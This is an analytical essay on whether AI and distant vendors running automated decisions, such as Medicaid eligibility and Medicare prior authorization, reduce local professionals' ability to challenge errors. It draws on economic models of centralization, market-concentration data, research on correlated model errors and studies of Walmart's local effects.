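# AI, Distant Expertise and the Local Capacity to Challenge Automated Decisions

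## How AI could weaken local checks on decisions

Banks, insurers and governments use software to help decide who gets a loan, a medical treatment or a public benefit. The firm that builds or runs the software is often far from the people affected. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and reporters who work near those people sell their services and, less visibly, dispute decisions made by outsiders. AI supplied from a distance could take over those services, leaving fewer local professionals to dispute decisions. But many places already have few such professionals, and AI might bring them expertise they never had, including expertise in challenging decisions.

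KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* describes the case of Marie Noon, a former bank manager who takes eight medications a day for a rare inflammatory disease. In August 2025 she applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, through a program for disabled people who work. The state refused in September, saying she earned too much and was not disabled. Noon said that when she phoned the state, the workers she reached knew nothing about the program. Her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down, which helped but did not correct the state's decision.

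Anastassia Kolosova, an attorney with the advocacy group Disability Rights Michigan, concluded that the state's computer system had probably failed to register Noon's disability, although the state already had the information to show it. The state had therefore used the wrong income formula. Medicaid should count only half of what some disabled applicants earn. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines while the appeals went on, and won coverage in January 2026.

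Deloitte, a global consulting firm, has operated Michigan's system under contracts worth about $768 million since 2006, and at least 25 states have hired it to build or run similar systems. The firm said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people, and the state said it knew of no widespread problem. It is unclear how common the error was, but an attorney in the state had to work through one file to get this instance reversed. It is not obvious who else nearby could have found the error and forced a correction.

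### Terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person or business that software makes or largely settles. The software can be anything from a fixed formula to a modern AI model. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress, groups AI and rules-based algorithms together. *Calculated Need*, a study of home-care eligibility by Osman, Paul and Weil for the research group Upturn, also includes spreadsheets and decision trees. A refusal is much the same for the person who receives it whichever of these produced it, but the type of software matters to whoever has to challenge it. A lawyer who gets hold of a points formula can redo the sum by hand, which nobody can do with a large AI model.

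A vendor is the outside firm that builds or runs a decision system for an insurer, bank, court or government. A local professional is a lawyer, doctor, loan officer, accountant, auditor or journalist who works where the people affected live. Kolosova counts as local in a slightly broader sense. Her organization covers all of Michigan, but she could talk to Noon, read her papers and press the state agency that had refused her.

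What such a person knows is often difficult to pass on to people elsewhere. In *Information*, the finance scholars Liberti and Petersen (2018) call information hard when people can record it as numbers, send it impersonally and read it the same way anywhere. A record of bills paid on time is hard. Information is soft when the context and the person who collected it are part of its meaning, as with a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest. A lender can score honesty from one to five, but the score is useful elsewhere only if everyone means the same thing by a three. Hard and soft are ends of a continuum, and people can make soft information harder. In the nineteenth century, American credit bureaus gathered opinions from merchants, lawyers and bankers in each town and reduced them to ratings that a distant seller could use. This "hardening" let trade spread but lost whatever information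 the ratings left out. Economic models built on the distinction suggest that small firms with few layers of management make better use of soft information.

A Medicare pilot program shows the same process at work today. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, began requiring prior authorization for 13 services in Oklahoma and five other states, which means it must approve those treatments before it will pay for them. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for one of these treatments, a spinal injection. After the program began, his clinic wanted him to make an extra trip, which he said was only to fill out a form reporting again how he felt. The severity of his pain is very soft information, and the form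 is an attempt to turn it into hard information.

AI that reads ordinary prose should make some of this easier, because doctors can send their notes without anyone first reducing them to a score. But the notes can still be misread. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and received a refusal that cited numbness. It is unknown whether software or a human reviewer misread the notes; the chief executive of the vendor for Oklahoma said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. Webb could see the mistake at once because he had examined the patient.

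Local scrutiny means that people in the place affected contest, appeal and audit decisions. Contesting a decision means disputing it with whoever made it. In the Medicare pilot, a doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another doctor. Appealing means taking the decision to a higher reviewer, as a doctor or patient can once Medicare has refused the claim itself. Auditing means examining many decisions for a pattern of error. Mental health advocates in Michigan did this informally in 2024, when they told the state that disabled people were ending up in a plan that covered only sexual health and family planning. A January 2025 change to Deloitte's system blocks approval for that plan until the state has checked every other kind of coverage. The state maintains that the change was "not to correct system errors."

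### What exactly moves away

Centralization means moving decisions to fewer and more distant organizations. Ownership of a system, control of its rules and the location of the work can each be centralized separately, and the remedy for a bad decision depends on which of them has been centralized.

Michigan owns its eligibility system and, by Deloitte's account, sets the policy the system carries out. But in 2010 the state's auditors reported that Michigan could not maintain and operate the system by itself, because the contractor had not passed its knowledge and skills to state officials. The state says it can now do so.

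Responsibility is split differently in home care. Private organizations write many of the questionnaires that assessors use, including Missouri's, which belongs to one of the most widely used families. But each state decides which answers count and how many points a person needs, usually with consultants' help. According to the fact sheet for Upturn's *Calculated Need*, researchers ran one real person's assessment through the formulas of five jurisdictions and found that the person qualified for care in Nebraska and Mississippi but not in Missouri, New Jersey or Washington, DC. The questionnaire's maker did not set those formulas, so complaining to it about a denial would not have addressed the cause.

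In the Medicare pilot, the rules were already national or regional and officially have not changed, but the judgment about whether a given patient meets them has moved to vendors. Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, is based in Winter Park, Florida, and uses proprietary technology. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits federal programs for Congress, the vendor reviews the request, and the regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills pays or refuses based on the vendor's conclusion. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, by Hanson, quotes the decision's finding that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on every refusal, though some doctors in Washington State doubt that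 this happens.

### The argument and its four links

The concern about local checks is a chain of cause and effect:

1. A distant supplier takes over a service.
2. Local professionals lose income or skill, or leave.
3. People contest, appeal or audit fewer decisions.
4. More errors stand.

Any of these can fail to follow from the one before, and each has a rival claim.

Takeover is the easiest to document. Besides Deloitte's 25 states, there is a $50 billion federal program for rural health. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) predicts that the program will flood rural America with AI tools, despite little evidence that these improve access or health there. A counterargument is that there was often no local service to take over, or that the local judgment was poor. Before the pilot, Medicare mostly took the treating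 doctor's word, and reviewers examined fewer than 1% of claims by hand. Medicare also pays doctors for each service. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), though otherwise hostile to the pilot, acknowledges that this can encourage doctors to order too much. Federal inspectors had warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the services now under review, rose by nearly 700% in two years. The official in charge of the pilot concedes that only a small percentage of providers commit fraud, waste or abuse. Still, a doctor who appeals a refusal may be defending either a patient or a fee, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

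It is much less clear whether local professionals then decline. Deloitte did not take Kolosova's clients, and Humata does not treat back pain. Distant review can even create local work. The policy director of Washington's state medical association told Howie (2026), for *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, that physicians' groups had already hired full-time staff to handle private insurers' authorizations and that the Medicare pilot was now pulling clinicians away from patients as well. He was describing less time for medicine, not fewer doctors. A vendor would reply that good automation gives the time back, and MACPAC does count lighter administrative work among its possible benefits. AI also cannot drive out professionals from a town that never had them or where nobody could pay their fees.

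Scrutiny could shrink even where the professionals stay, because it is exhausting. Noon, who calls herself tech-savvy, says she wanted to give up many times. Free legal help is scarce, and Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) point out in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that many of the organizations offering it are not allowed to bring class actions. Their lawyers work on individual appeals, and winning one doesn't change the algorithm. Secrecy also makes audits harder. Upturn's researchers sent records requests to all 50 states but, even counting documents already public, obtained the working formulas of only five jurisdictions.

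But refusals also provoke people to appeal, which suggests that automation does not deter everyone from challenging decisions. The Medicare pilot has led to more appeals, and in private Medicare plans the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

Scrutiny from a distance may also be more effective than local scrutiny. When Missouri published a draft home-care formula in 2018, Upturn and other outside specialists joined local legal advocates and care providers to audit it before it took effect. They projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. The state changed the formula, and the final version removed far fewer people. Individual appeals could not have achieved this. In the Medicare pilot, a lawsuit by EFF, a digital-rights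 group, led to the release of about 1,000 pages of government records in September 2026 and more in October. The records include letters in which Medicare reprimanded four of its six vendors over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusal.

These distant auditors had local help, however. Medicare's letter to Washington State's vendor cited complaints from local providers, and EFF's records include pages of comments from medical offices in Ohio. In Missouri, the outside specialists worked beside people who knew the clients. If national bodies rely on reports from local professionals to decide where to look, then local and distant scrutiny are partly complements, and losing one would weaken the other.

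Finally, fewer challenges don't necessarily leave more errors uncorrected, because the number of errors made can change too. A vendor's system might be more accurate than a tired official or a biased loan officer. Local scrutiny also misses some kinds of mistakes. Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, told Medicare shortly before the launch that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Some of those approvals were presumably wrong, but only an audit would find them because patients don't appeal approvals.

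### An illustration of what appeals correct

A simple formula connects the last two links:

errors corrected = wrong decisions × share appealed × share of those appeals won

For example, if patients appeal 12% of 100 wrong refusals and win 80% of those appeals, reviewers correct about 10 refusals (100 × 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6). If patients appeal only 4% and win at the same rate, reviewers correct about 3.

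Losing two-thirds of all corrections raises the number of uncorrected errors only from about 90 to about 97, because so few people appealed to begin with. On these numbers, a modest gain in accuracy would offset the loss. If a new system made 93 wrong refusals where the old one made 100, it would leave no more errors uncorrected than before, even with appeals at 4%.

The formula leaves out two effects that strengthen the case for concern. Appeals may make the decision-maker more careful. Vendors in the Medicare pilot earn money on requests they refuse but lose it when a refusal is overturned on appeal, so a vendor that expects few appeals has less reason to be careful. Audits can also reduce the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a single faulty rule causes 40 of the 100 wrong refusals. An audit that gets the rule fixed prevents all 40 the following year, four times the number corrected by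 appeals, and keeps preventing them in later years. If complaints from local professionals trigger audits, losing those professionals would do more harm through missed audits than through missed appeals.

### Natural experiments

Little research follows all four links in one place. Even a single link is hard to test by simple comparison, because a town that has lost its lawyers or its bank may have been getting poorer anyway. A natural experiment can help separate cause from coincidence by using a change outside the subjects' control, such as a new law or a merger. The Medicare pilot could serve as one because it began in only six states. Researchers can compare how appeals and treatment changed in those states and in the others, provided both groups were following similar trends before January 2026.

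## The economic case for and against centralization by AI

The case for leaving many decisions to local people goes back to a dispute about socialist planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of what people need to know to decide well concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to leave half empty, though he granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. A planning board has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Those details may be what matters for the decision, and they change from day to day. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to decide. This local knowledge is close to soft information, though Hayek worried as much about how quickly it goes stale as about how hard it is to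 pass on.

Hayek argued that people with local knowledge also need to fit their choices to the rest of the economy, and that prices let them do so. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without needing to know why. Public benefits have no such price signal. When a state office applies the wrong income formula to a disabled applicant, it may learn of the mistake only if someone complains or appeals.

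### A headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether Hayek's conclusion would hold if AI could do all the cognitive work people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. The parties first agree on who will own each café. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat, and then they divide the proceeds. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and the owner decides whatever they leave open. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if talks with headquarters fail. This strengthens her bargaining position, so she has more reason to put in effort beforehand.

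Two numbers describe the trade-off:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α (alpha) is what a manager can achieve alone, as a share of what the same extra effort would yield if she worked with headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join the venture. A manager joins before headquarters in half of those orders, so what she can do alone gets a weight of one-half. What she adds when only headquarters is there gets one-sixth, and what she adds to the complete group gets one-third. That last part is the same whoever owns the cafés. Call the value of a little extra effort by a manager working with headquarters and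 one café 1. The rest of her reward for that effort is then

1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café, or

λ/6 if headquarters owns both.

Under central ownership she has no café to run alone, so she loses the α/2, but coordination makes her work with headquarters more valuable. Her reward is larger under central ownership when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Above this threshold, all three parties work harder under central ownership, so it produces more. Below the threshold, the managers work less, but central ownership can still produce more if extra effort by headquarters makes up for it.

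Hayek's argument applies if we also assume that a café is worthless without knowledge of its customers. Suppose only the manager can hold that knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, because it lacks the other manager's know-how. Central ownership then brings no coordination gain and only takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership is better. AI reverses this result if it turns local know-how into data that headquarters can hold, such as by learning from sales records or from transcripts of how the best staff handle customers. The condition above then applies again.

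AI also favors the center by letting headquarters process more. In the past, even a headquarters with every fact in its files could not have attended to them all. Let N be the number of local units and K the number that headquarters can process, and assume that only those K units produce the coordination gain. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more productive whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

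With ten units and an α of 0.2, the second factor is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process five units, λ has to exceed about 2.49, so coordination must more than double the value of extra effort. If headquarters can process all ten, λ only has to exceed about 1.24. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any actual firm, so the formula can indicate a direction but cannot forecast an outcome.

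The general condition also adds up effort across all the managers, so it can hide a drop in effort by some of them. With K at five, the five managers whose units headquarters cannot process lose their fallback and get no coordination gain in return, so they have less reason to make an effort than they would as owners, however large λ is. If those units are the small and remote ones, a chain could become more productive overall while its service there got worse.

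Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite firms that centralized with much simpler software as early evidence. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used an expert system to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out samples, and Walmart's head office took over stocking decisions from its store managers. Across the US private sector, the share of sales going to the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. These trends are consistent with the model but had other causes too, and national figures can mislead about any one town. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that national concentration in product markets rose from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell (cited in the literature review in Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Local concentration can fall when a national chain opens in a town, because residents gain another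 place to shop.

### Why local people might learn less

A café owner who studies her neighborhood's tastes raises both the joint revenue and what she could earn without the chain. If the chain owns the café, only the joint revenue motivates her. A large λ can make up for the lost incentive, but then her motivation depends on headquarters continuing to coordinate her work.

An earlier example shows how local work can continue while local bargaining power disappears. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes a wholesaler who needs a retailer's knowledge of local customers. While each controls essential information, they split the revenue equally and both hold back some effort. The retailer's surplus, after the cost of effort, is 3/32. Once the wholesaler can get the local information another way, it can hire the retailer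 just for labor. Both then work twice as hard, and the total surplus rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4. But the retailer's revenue stays the same, and the extra work reduces its surplus to zero. This version assumes that the wholesaler can write effort into a contract. Learning about a neighborhood is hard to specify in a contract, so the later model predicts that people may do less of it.

According to the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarizes theoretical work by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, when people learn to solve their own problems, they also add to the general knowledge that others use. If AI agents give them good answers anyway, they learn less, and that shared knowledge shrinks and could collapse. Acemoglu (2023) similarly reads Hayek as concerned with creating information and adapting to change as much as with using existing information. For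 example, an AI system may have all the information a town's loan officers had last year, but someone still has to find out what has changed since.

That is relevant to whether local professionals keep their skills, the second link in the argument about local checks. So far the case for it is theoretical.

### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list several reasons why decisions might stay local. Some situations are too rare to leave much data, and some signals, such as a facial expression, are clearest to someone in the room. Local people may also react faster in turbulent times. Even an economy run wholly by AI would need some local control where messages take too long, as they do between Earth and Mars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Laws and preferences are more lasting reasons to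 keep decisions local because they don't depend on what AI can do. A country can insist on a human judge, or require that people be able to contest a decision, even where a central system would be cheaper.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in the published reply *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that AI's main effect is to centralize. He points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI makes the head office's skills portable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but think the center still has the advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

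Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of λ, which surely varies by service. Stocking ten stores together saves money, but there is little to gain from centrally directing the drafting of wills in different towns. A distant AI supplier might still take over that work because it is cheaper, but that advantage differs from the one in the model.

Goldfarb also expects AI to give one person the abilities of a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge. Small firms do seem to use AI for work that a larger company would give to separate departments. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs program for small businesses, in which 64% used AI for written marketing content and 55% for strategy.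 These graduates are probably more motivated than most owners, and the survey did not measure results.

Whether this helps a town's professionals depends partly on what the AI is allowed to do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and take hard problems to more knowledgeable "solvers". AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can also work by itself helps the most knowledgeable people most and leads to higher total output. If autonomous AI is advanced enough to match the solvers, the least knowledgeable benefit too, because they can take their problems to it cheaply, but some human solvers have to go back to routine work. The model has no geography, but a small town's lawyer or accountant is a solver in this sense, and could lose the practice even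 if clients are better served.

Finally, Goldfarb argues that AI may spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did, provided that several competing models remain available. He thinks open models, which others can download and run themselves, would add to the competition. He acknowledges that wide access also has dangers, including easier cyberattacks and misinformation.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

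Antitrust agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Estimates for AI models fall on both sides of that threshold. Akimitsu puts the index at about 1,150 in July 2026, using data from OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open models had about 66% of the activity there, so its users may not resemble American hospitals or insurers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates 2,086 for early 2026, down from 4,558 three years before. It classes the market as only moderately concentrated, but 2,086 is above the current threshold for a highly concentrated market. Spending by large companies is even more concentrated. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had about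 56% of spending on models in a survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. That share alone adds more than 3,100 points to the index.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) explains that one popular source tracks how much companies use each model, another tracks which subscriptions they pay for, and the two draw on different sets of companies.

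The trend among AI companies supports Goldfarb's argument. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that the lead passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic within months. *State of AI* (2026) found that by late 2025 no open model had more than 25% of open-model use on OpenRouter. A year earlier, two models from one company had accounted for more than half. Concentration is far greater in AI hardware, where ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, but neither company decides who gets a loan or a medical treatment.

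For a person facing an automated decision, though, the number of AI models may be the wrong measure of centralization. A Medicaid applicant in Michigan has to use the one eligibility system that Deloitte runs for the state. Even if a dozen AI companies competed to supply that system, she would have nowhere else to apply. Competition helps the people assisting her more, because they can choose among many tools to check the decision.

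### Who uses AI, and where

Those tools spread unevenly. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that in early 2026, use among working-age people averaged 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in "micropolitan" counties, which center on smaller towns, and 16.2% in rural ones. Counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 averaged 28.6%, against 20.3% elsewhere, so some of the rural gap may come from age and the location of colleges. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) attributes part of the gap to differences in trust.

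The county figures in *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are estimates based on Microsoft's own data on the use of major AI services. Many counties have few users in the data, so the report uses a statistical model that also draws on neighboring counties and demographic information. The figure for any one small county is therefore uncertain.

Business use of AI also varies widely across the country. In the first half of 2026, 27.7% of firms in Washington, DC, used AI, compared with 18.9% nationally, 14.9% in Oklahoma and 13.5% in West Virginia, according to Census Bureau data cited in a Taiwanese news report, *美國企業AI導入速度不同調 各州使用率差異顯著* (方, 2026).

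The gap may be temporary. National use rose by three percentage points in a few months, and earlier technologies also took time to reach rural areas. In the meantime, people in rural areas can be subject to automated decisions without using AI themselves. Medicare's pilot applies to a farmer in Oklahoma even if he has never used a chatbot, but a patient in a city is more likely to have AI help in writing an appeal. None of these surveys covered the use of AI to challenge decisions, so they measure access to the tools and not local scrutiny.

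### People outside the firm

The arguments for and against centralization both concern how to organize production. The café manager and the franchiser both want the café to earn money, and the question is who should decide how. By contrast, the attorney who got Marie Noon's Medicaid refusal reversed was an outsider, working for the person harmed by the decision and against the state that had made it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's surplus is the output that headquarters and managers divide among themselves, and it does not include the value of an outsider getting a wrong refusal reversed.

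This means the model helps explain why a distant supplier might take over a service and why local people might then learn less, but does not establish that people would contest fewer decisions or that more errors would go uncorrected.

Another reason to want outsiders is that a central office could know everything the man on the spot knows and still decide against him because its interests differ from his. Acemoglu gives the extreme example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin did not lack information, and used what he had to take as much grain as possible. An insurer with perfect medical records could likewise refuse treatments that its own rules cover. Better data would not fix that, but a doctor or lawyer with no stake in the refusal might.

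### Errors that many places share

When many organizations rely on one model, which computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If three providers make independent mistakes at that rate, all three will reject a qualified applicant one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three use the same model, they will all reject her one time in ten, because applying to the other two only repeats the first decision.

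*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether developers can avoid this by training several models on the same data. This can work when an error comes from chance in the training process, because another run may not repeat it, but not when the data contain nothing about the kind of person concerned. For example, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. Every model trained on that sample may fail the group while scoring well overall. Real systems train on far more data, but a patient's combination of illness, job and place can be much rarer than one in a thousand.

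Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. People would probably also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

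The same researchers simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. The 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit and good judges would have turned them down too. Still, the simulation shows that a large number of firms may give little protection to someone the models misjudge.

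Shared errors also make it risky to have one AI check another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a lawyer asks an AI tool whether a refusal looks right, the tool could repeat the error that produced the refusal.

But a shared error is easier to correct everywhere once someone has found it, which strengthens the case for pooling scrutiny across places. For example, a flaw that wrongly refuses one applicant in 500 would produce about 20 wrong refusals a year in a system serving 50 counties with 200 applicants each. Most counties would see none, and a lawyer in one of the others would see a single odd case, win it and move on. Someone who collected all 20 could spot the common cause, and one repair would then protect all 50 counties. If each county had its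 own system or relied on its own officials, there might be no common cause to find.

The pool contains only the cases that someone appeals or reports. At the appeal rate in private Medicare plans, the 20 wrong refusals would lead to two or three appeals across 50 counties. Unless local professionals reported more of the refusals, even a diligent national auditor could easily mistake those few appeals for coincidence.

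## Chain stores and the professionals who served local shops

Chain retail is an older case of distant companies taking over local business. Research on Walmart provides evidence on whether local professionals then lose income or leave, which is the second step in the argument about local checks. It provides much less evidence on whether people then challenge fewer decisions.

Goetz and Rupasingha (2006), in *Wal-Mart and Social Capital*, propose that Walmart may reduce a town's social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate, by driving away local professionals. They argue that an independent hardware store finds people in town to check its lease, prepare its taxes and lend it money, while Walmart does such work at its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, or sends it abroad. As independent shops close, their lawyers, accountants and bankers lose clients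 and move away. Goetz and Rupasingha say that these professionals are typically community leaders who can head off conflicts and get neighbors to act together.

Software helped chains such as Mrs. Fields Cookies and Walmart move decisions from store managers to headquarters. Local accountants could have lost work even without it, because a chain can run one finance department for all its stores and could have done so with paper ledgers.

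### Whether shops hired locally, and whether they closed

Small surveys support the claim that independent shops hire professionals nearby. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *The Economic Impact of Locally Owned Businesses vs. Chains* (2003) covers eight businesses in coastal Maine. All of them used locally owned banks, and they also hired local accountants. MECEP's *Buying Locally Pays Big Dividends for Maine's Economy* (2011) reports that 28 businesses in Greater Portland spent 81% of their professional-services money in the area and most of the rest elsewhere in Maine. Neither group had access to a chain's accounts, so both estimated chains' local spending from public figures. The surveys also don't report how much the shops paid in fees, so they can't show what share of a lawyer's income came from shops.

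It is less clear how many shops close. The magazine Choices reports an estimate by the economist Emek Basker that Walmart's entry displaces an average of four small retailers within five years. If all four had paid the same accountant $3,000 a year, and the accountant's practice took in $200,000, it would lose 6% of its income. That would hurt the practice but probably not close it.

*Walmart Impact on the Finance and Insurance Industry* (Hall, Hayes and Swinney, 2020) reviews other research that found Walmart had no significant effect on the number of small businesses in Iowa. Some of the damage may occur outside the town that gets the store. Kenneth Stone found that mid-sized Iowa towns with a Walmart did better than those without one, while towns of under 5,000 people lost $2.46 billion in sales between 1983 and 1996 as discount chains spread. *The Wal-Mart effect* (Paruchuri, Baum and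 Potere) also found that the impact on independent shops in Florida depended on how close they were to a Walmart and how much their market overlapped with its own. A county average could therefore hide the loss of a village's accountant if the county seat gained one.

### The study of 2,978 counties

Goetz and Rupasingha compared social capital across 2,978 US counties rather than following individual shops or professionals. Their index combines the number of associations and nonprofits per 10,000 residents, turnout in the 2000 presidential election, and the response rate to the 2000 census. The associations range from political and professional organizations to bowling alleys and golf courses. The index is the first principal component of these measures, the weighted sum that captures the most variation in them. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.3.

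Goetz and Rupasingha note that Walmart avoids places where social capital, and resistance to the company, are high. Anyone who simply compared counties could therefore mistake existing civic weakness for an effect of Walmart. To reduce this problem, the researchers replaced the actual number of stores added between 1987 and 1998 with the number predicted by a separate equation for Walmart's locations. This method works only if the factors behind the prediction affect social capital solely through the new stores. They made no such correction for stores already open in 1987.

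The table shows Goetz and Rupasingha's results. Each coefficient is the difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of Walmart exposure, after adjusting for income, education, age and other county characteristics.

| Outcome | County average | Stores per 10,000 residents, 1987 | Stores added by 1998 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social capital index | 0 | −0.130 | −0.198 |
| Associations per 10,000 residents | 13.1 | 0.083 (not significant) | −0.875 |
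| Voter turnout, % | 53.7 | −2.313 | −0.641 |
| Nonprofits per 10,000 residents | 5.9 | −1.058 | −0.527 |
| Census response, % | 62.5 | 2.046 | 0.080 (not significant) |
| Church adherence, % | 53.2 | 6.114 | −3.916 |

Goetz and Rupasingha write that the effect on the index "is not large". The average county had 0.10 stores per 10,000 residents in 1987 and a predicted gain of 0.58 stores. Multiplying these by the coefficients gives a combined drop in the index of about 0.13, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

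The results also differ across the separate measures. Counties with more stores in 1987 had higher census response and church adherence, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Adding stores was associated with lower church adherence but had no clear relationship with census response. The study compares counties at the end of the decade, so it does not show that social capital fell in any of them.

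Goetz and Rupasingha assumed that professionals left but did not measure whether they did. They included professional employment only as a control, using its share of each county's jobs in 1990. Counties with a higher share had more social capital, by 0.034 on the index for each percentage point. At that rate, the share would have to fall by almost six percentage points, from an average of 21%, to account for the drop in social capital associated with one added store.

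One store could hardly cause that. Perhaps the lawyers and bankers who served shops mattered far more to civic life than professionals on average, who presumably include teachers and nurses. Otherwise, most of the effect must have had another cause. Goetz and Rupasingha suggest that shoppers who drive to the edge of town have fewer chances to meet and talk downtown.

### A contrary result

Art Carden, Charles Courtemanche and Jeremy Meiners published a contrary study in *Public Choice* in 2009. According to Good Authority's *Does Walmart Hurt Social Capital*, most of their estimates of Walmart's effect were statistically insignificant. They used surveys of individuals as well as county data. They measured exposure both as stores per 10,000 residents and as the sum of that figure over the years since 1979, so that a slow effect could show up.

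In an opinion piece for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, the three economists say the activities they studied included team sports, card games, worship, club meetings, dinner parties, voting and volunteering. They write that even the statistically significant negative effects were extremely small, and that any overall effect was more likely to be positive. Walmart could plausibly help because people who spend less time and money on shopping have more of both for activities such as bowling with friends.

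Goetz and Rupasingha mostly counted organizations and voters, while the *Public Choice* study also covered how individuals spend their time. A town could keep its clubs and dinner parties but lose its lawyer, or the one person who knew how to appeal a tax assessment, and neither study would show that loss. The two studies' findings on civic life in general are fairly similar, since the effect in Goetz and Rupasingha's 2006 study is also small.

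### Counting the professionals

Hall and colleagues directly studied some of the professionals who were expected to leave. Using data on Nebraska counties from 2003 to 2014, they measured each county's cumulative exposure to Walmart Supercenters, the company's largest stores, many of which offer financial services. Greater exposure had no clear relationship with the number of banks or the overall number of finance and insurance offices. It was associated with slightly more insurance agencies, and with fewer finance and insurance employees but higher total pay.

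The loss of jobs was small. A year with one Supercenter per 10,000 residents was associated with about two fewer finance and insurance employees per 10,000 residents, compared with an average of 152. Both this result and the increase in insurance agencies fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Accountants seem to have done at least as well. According to the later paper, Hall and Swinney found in 2016 that accounting firms had more employees and higher payrolls where Walmart exposure was greater. Their results for the number of firms were mixed.

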